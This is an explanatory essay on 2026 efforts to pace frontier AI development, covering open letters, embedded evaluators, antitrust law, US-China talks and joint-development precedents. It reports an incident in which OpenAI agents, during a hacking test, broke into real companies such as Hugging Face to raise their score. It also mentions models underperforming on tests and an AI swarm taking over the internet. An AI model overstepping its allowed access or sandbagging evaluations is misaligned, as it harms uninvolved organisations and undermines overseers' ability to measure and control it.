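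An early attempt at cooperation came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. No leading laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. The letter offered no method of checking compliance, and few of its signatories ran a leading laboratory, so laboratory directors learned little from it about what their competitors would do.

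### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into real companies to try to get a better score. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman later said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

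The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities improve. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They were much closer to the decisions than the signatories of the 2023 letter, and they asked for much less.

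Dario Amodei, who had signed the statement, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone else did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
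- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei gave two reasons for proposing this now. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

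He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of such work would greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to prefer a pause now to one then, but it is less fair to the letter's signers, who also wanted time to set up regulators and auditors, which the companies were still asking for three years later.

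Amodei had also changed his mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he described humanity as entering a rite of passage that was "turbulent and inevitable", and called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. In November he still considered stopping infeasible, but said that developers needed to slow down. He can reconcile the two positions by saying that powerful AI is inevitable but its speed is not, and that pacing is not a substantial slowdown, since progress will "still seem fast". But an extra year or two is a long time in a field where he measures danger in months. The physical and economic facts that had made slowing look untenable in January were much the same in September, but he had come to think that not slowing down was more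 dangerous, and more of his competitors seemed to agree.

### Knowing that the others know

Suppose two companies would each slow down if they thought the other probably would. A go-between privately tells each director that the other would like to slow down. But neither director knows whether the other has been told too, so each may still expect the other to keep racing out of fear. A public statement solves this problem because everyone can see that everyone else has read it. Game theorists call the result common knowledge.

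John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind also signed, which showed everyone in the industry that some insiders wanted the option of slowing down too. But commenters spoke for themselves, and their views don't commit their employers to anything.

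The chief executives came closer to committing themselves in September. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Altman, Musk and other industry leaders all said within days that AI development needed to slow down. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. A Google scientist who signed the July statement described Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as a prominent supporter of being able to slow down.

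Earlier, according to Lawfare, one leading company had said that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did so as well. In an assurance game, such a conditional offer is the right move, because the company loses no ground if the others race, and a slowdown starts if they make the same offer. The difficulty is deciding which developers count as "at or near" the frontier. If a Chinese company seven months behind counts, its refusal alone would release all the Californian companies from their offers. If it is left out, it may catch up with the companies that slow down within a year.

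Describing AI development as a race has both helped and hindered cooperation. In his comment on the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" to argue that everyone must slow down together. But that description also gives each reader a reason to doubt that the others will slow down.

### Evaluators with office badges

Outside testers usually get a finished model for a few weeks. They can find out what it does, but not whether its developer skipped a safety check during training or has started on a successor it had agreed to delay. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators from an independent testing group such as METR would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would examine the training process as well as the model, check that the company was keeping its promises, and report incidents. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

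Evaluators would help an agreement between competitors mainly by passing a small amount of information between companies that don't trust each other. A rival needs to know only whether Anthropic has kept to an agreed limit, and evaluators could tell it this without revealing anything else, such as how Anthropic trains its models. Each company would have to trust the evaluators with its secrets, which is harder if the same organisation works inside several companies. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI also could not report on a company that did not let them in.

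Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work on the premises. This precedent also shows that access alone does not ensure that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. They had legal powers over the bank but were slow to use them. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such powers and can only publish their findings, if their contract allows it, or leave.

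Evaluators also need something to measure. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be the simplest to check, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, suggests that it would work badly. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms accounted for most recent progress, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model, so a limit that applied only above it would not have covered most of those Claude models.

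Suppose that better algorithms make each unit of computing five times as useful every year, and that developers also double the amount of computing they use. Effective computing power then grows tenfold a year. If an agreement froze the amount of computing, better algorithms would still produce fivefold growth, which is 70% of the original speed on the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use. An agreement to pace AI development therefore has to limit capabilities themselves, but people disagree much more about how to measure capabilities than about how to measure computing. A developer can also learn which tests count and make its model underperform on them.

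### Is it legal to slow down together?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models looks very much like such a restriction. Amodei had therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

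Courts do not usually infer an agreement merely because competitors act alike, and saying the same thing in public is weaker evidence than acting alike. But if the companies did make an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. The argument for pacing is partly that competition in AI is dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who believes this should ask Congress to change the law.

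Courts have reason to be suspicious when rival companies agree to slow a technology down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of having conspired since the 1950s to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. If they did conspire, the public breathed dirtier air as a result. A court reviewing an agreement to slow AI cannot easily tell whether the companies are protecting people or protecting their profits from expensive competition.

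Companies may legally join together to ask the government for rules, even rules that would limit competition. The July statement is a request of this kind, so it carries little antitrust risk. For cooperation between the companies themselves, Congress could pass an exemption from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already allows the president to approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The race narrative could help here, since an administration that regards AI as vital to security would find it easier to justify using that law, but it would also have to believe that slowing down made the country more secure. Meanwhile, Lawfare argues, legal uncertainty discourages companies even from cooperation that a court might allow.

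### What a promise is worth

An agreement needs enforcement most in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the variant of Katzke and Futerman's game in which a state gets 12 from racing alone, 10 if both sides hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance *d* of being caught early, in which case the other side races too. Cheating is then worth 12 × (1 − *d*) + *d* on average, which is less than 10 once *d* is more than about 18%. So even where each side would like to cheat, a modest chance of early detection may be enough to prevent it without a world court. This works only if the other side can still catch up. If AI research is speeding itself up, a rival who discovers the cheating six months late may be too far behind to deter it by threatening to race.

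A government can enforce rules among companies in its own country. The White House took a small step towards this on 29 September, when it published its Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). According to Amodei, the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. It is voluntary, so companies can legally ignore it.

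In November he outlined legislation that would go further. It would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and host embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people, and to control the pace of frontier AI more generally. Anthropic has taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily. State law might already make such promises partly enforceable, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would not deter a company that expected to earn billions from an early release.

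The table lists what each step of 2026 committed people to.

| Date | Step | Who is bound | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' statement | Nobody | It is a request to the American government |
| 12 September | Amodei's three steps | Anthropic, by its own promise | Admit embedded evaluators |
| Mid-September | Altman's reply | OpenAI, by its own promise | Admit embedded evaluators |
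| 25–26 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, politically | Meet again and set up the channel |
| 29 September | White House accord | Nobody in law | Companies may follow it voluntarily |
| November | Amodei's outline for legislation | Nobody unless legislators adopt it | Anthropic follows parts of it by choice |
| 4 December | Anthropic's post on measurement | Nobody | It informs a future limit |

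No published measurement shows that frontier AI slowed after any of these steps, and the companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn. This is weak evidence against pacing, because none of the steps set a limit and only a few months have passed. The pledges have so far produced some evaluators and a proposal for a law. Two halts did happen in 2026, each within days, but they resulted from an accident and a government order rather than cooperation. OpenAI stopped training after its own agents' attack. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). The suspension took the models away from users but need not have slowed research.

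### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva. Little came of the meeting, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, because the Americans sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the Americans to lift export controls. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi did agree that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

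The two governments held no further official talks on AI safety until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he and Xi then agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September, both governments announced that they would hold another exchange in November and create a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

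A channel between Washington and Beijing could stop either government from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack. If a swarm like OpenAI's escaped from a test and attacked Chinese hospitals, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers. A call from Washington within the hour might persuade them that it was an accident. But Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for a call or what the caller must disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements do not reveal who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The channel is also useful only if both sides have agreed to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a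 Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's request for a call.

Chinese negotiators seem to want the gaps filled. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the talks. It listed three topics for November: a shared system for grading AI risks, precise rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI in wider US–China exchanges, with more countries having a say. The rules would cover which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what would happen to a government that failed to report.

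It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a date for separate talks. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but on 24 November Abiri, in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue only as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that a separate session had been held.

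The Shenzhen meeting produced two understandings. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in any major military action. This extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, though nobody has explained how either side would verify the other's compliance. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and on the day of the meeting Trump said that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

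Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent saw no conflict between this and the dialogue, arguing that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing may see the same measure as proof that the United States wants everyone to follow safety rules while it keeps the chips for itself. The Carnegie Endowment opposes offering China chips in exchange for safety commitments, because China could keep the chips and break its promises. Holding the first dialogue within trade talks makes such an exchange easier to propose, and so may recreate the misunderstanding of Geneva.

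Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, and that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations. Pressure may be why Beijing talks at all. But if the security dilemma is at work, pressure also gives Beijing a reason to build whatever would free it from that pressure, which is hard to reconcile with asking it to slow down.

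Even willing leaders need officials who can carry out what they agree to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Otherwise a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The lack of such agencies is a more practical obstacle than mistrust, and either government could build its own without waiting for the other.

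*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* considers a light but formal system for reporting incidents relatively achievable, and suggests that it could also help the two countries share what they understand about threats to both. Abiri thinks the countries should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, because a report comes only after something has gone wrong. According to ABC News, Amodei ranks possible agreements in a similar order of difficulty. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, shared testing before release harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement the hardest. He compares a speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side with its deterrent. However, satellites could count missiles, and nobody has an equivalent way to count improvements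 to an algorithm.

### Who should set the pace, and how slow?

Critics such as David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, think AI companies should not set the pace of development. The companies would choose how to measure progress, when to slow down and which exceptions to allow. A pace that gives today's leaders time to make their models safe also gives them time to lock in their customers, and the standards might favor the companies that wrote them over newcomers. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers this objection, because legislators would then decide, but they would be working from his outline and largely from measurements that only the companies can make.

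A more common fear is that pacing would let China overtake the United States. The time American companies can gain by slowing down alone depends on the size of their lead and hardly at all on how much they slow. If they are seven months ahead and slow to half speed while their Chinese rivals carry on, the lead lasts fourteen months. In that time the Americans make seven months' worth of progress, so they gain seven months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of their speed, the lead lasts just over nine months and they again gain seven, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

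He therefore wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement. If controls reduced Chinese developers to 80% of their present speed, American companies at half speed could gain nearly a year before anyone passed them. An American slowdown might itself also slow Chinese developers, to the extent that they learn by copying American models. So the critics are right that pacing by the democracies alone has limits, but wrong if they think it would necessarily mean losing the lead at once.

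*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei from the opposite side, for treating China as a rival that his company must help America beat. The race narrative in Amodei's plan reassures Washington that America can slow down without losing its lead, but it also signals to Beijing that the slowdown is designed to preserve that lead. Chinese officials have little reason to join an agreement on those terms unless they fear losing control of AI more than they mind coming second.

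Some people, including those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think pacing is too weak; the institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence altogether. The disagreement is largely about how quickly extra time reduces the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and each additional year of safety research halves it, two years bring it down to 5%, and there is a strong case for pacing. If the chance is 90% and each year removes a tenth of it, two years leave it at 73%, and only a halt makes sense. Nobody has good evidence for either rate. Supporters of a halt could still welcome pacing, because the methods developed to verify limits on the speed of development could also be used to verify a halt.

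### Building it together

Rivals who develop a technology jointly have less reason to race. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Its members contribute roughly according to national income. It does no military work and publishes its results. Scientists from East and West worked there during the Cold War.

People who call for a "CERN for AI" want different things. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international institution with the exclusive right to build advanced AI, and a moratorium for everyone else. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison for a €20 billion fund to build very large computing centres in Europe, so that European companies and scientists could develop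 the most advanced models. Talk of an AI race helped her raise the money, but the fund would add another competitor.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams usually makes a disaster less likely, while adding a well-funded competitor usually makes it more likely. A consortium with exclusive rights would end the race, but only if governments could detect and stop every rival project, which again depends on verification. It would also put the most powerful technology in the world under one management. CERN's members pay less than $2 billion a year in total, far less than Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI.

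Cooperation was also easier at CERN than it is in AI because nobody expected to make money or win a war with the particles its physicists were looking for. Joint control failed for nuclear technology, where more was at stake. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans would give up their bombs only after an inspection system was working, but the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the plan collapsed.

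William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a less demanding precedent in *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* (2025). Intelsat was a consortium that the United States and ten other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States held a majority of the shares at first, which made the arrangement acceptable to the US government, and other countries joined because a share in a working system was better than starting late on their own. Competition with the Soviet Union helped bring the consortium about, but the Soviets stayed out and later founded a rival system. A similar consortium for AI could therefore unite America's allies without changing the competition with China.

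Shared safety research requires less of rivals than shared development. The best precedent is the campaign against smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide effort in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, the United States supplied money and the programme's director, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Both governments wanted the credit, but neither lost anything when the other succeeded. AI safety research is only partly similar, because a method that makes a model reliably obey its owner also makes it a better weapon. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues judged verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable subjects for cooperation, since they reveal relatively little that a rival could exploit. Verification research is also what an agreement on the pace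 of AI development most needs.

Fear of helping a rival has limited even ordinary scientific cooperation. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. When the United States and China renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI. Government scientists from the two countries can therefore study earthquakes together under the agreement, but it doesn't cover joint research on how to stop an AI system from escaping.

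American companies face fewer legal barriers to cooperating with one another but have still found it difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models in 2026 but did not. Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has included a more ambitious promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies, and the company has never announced that one does.
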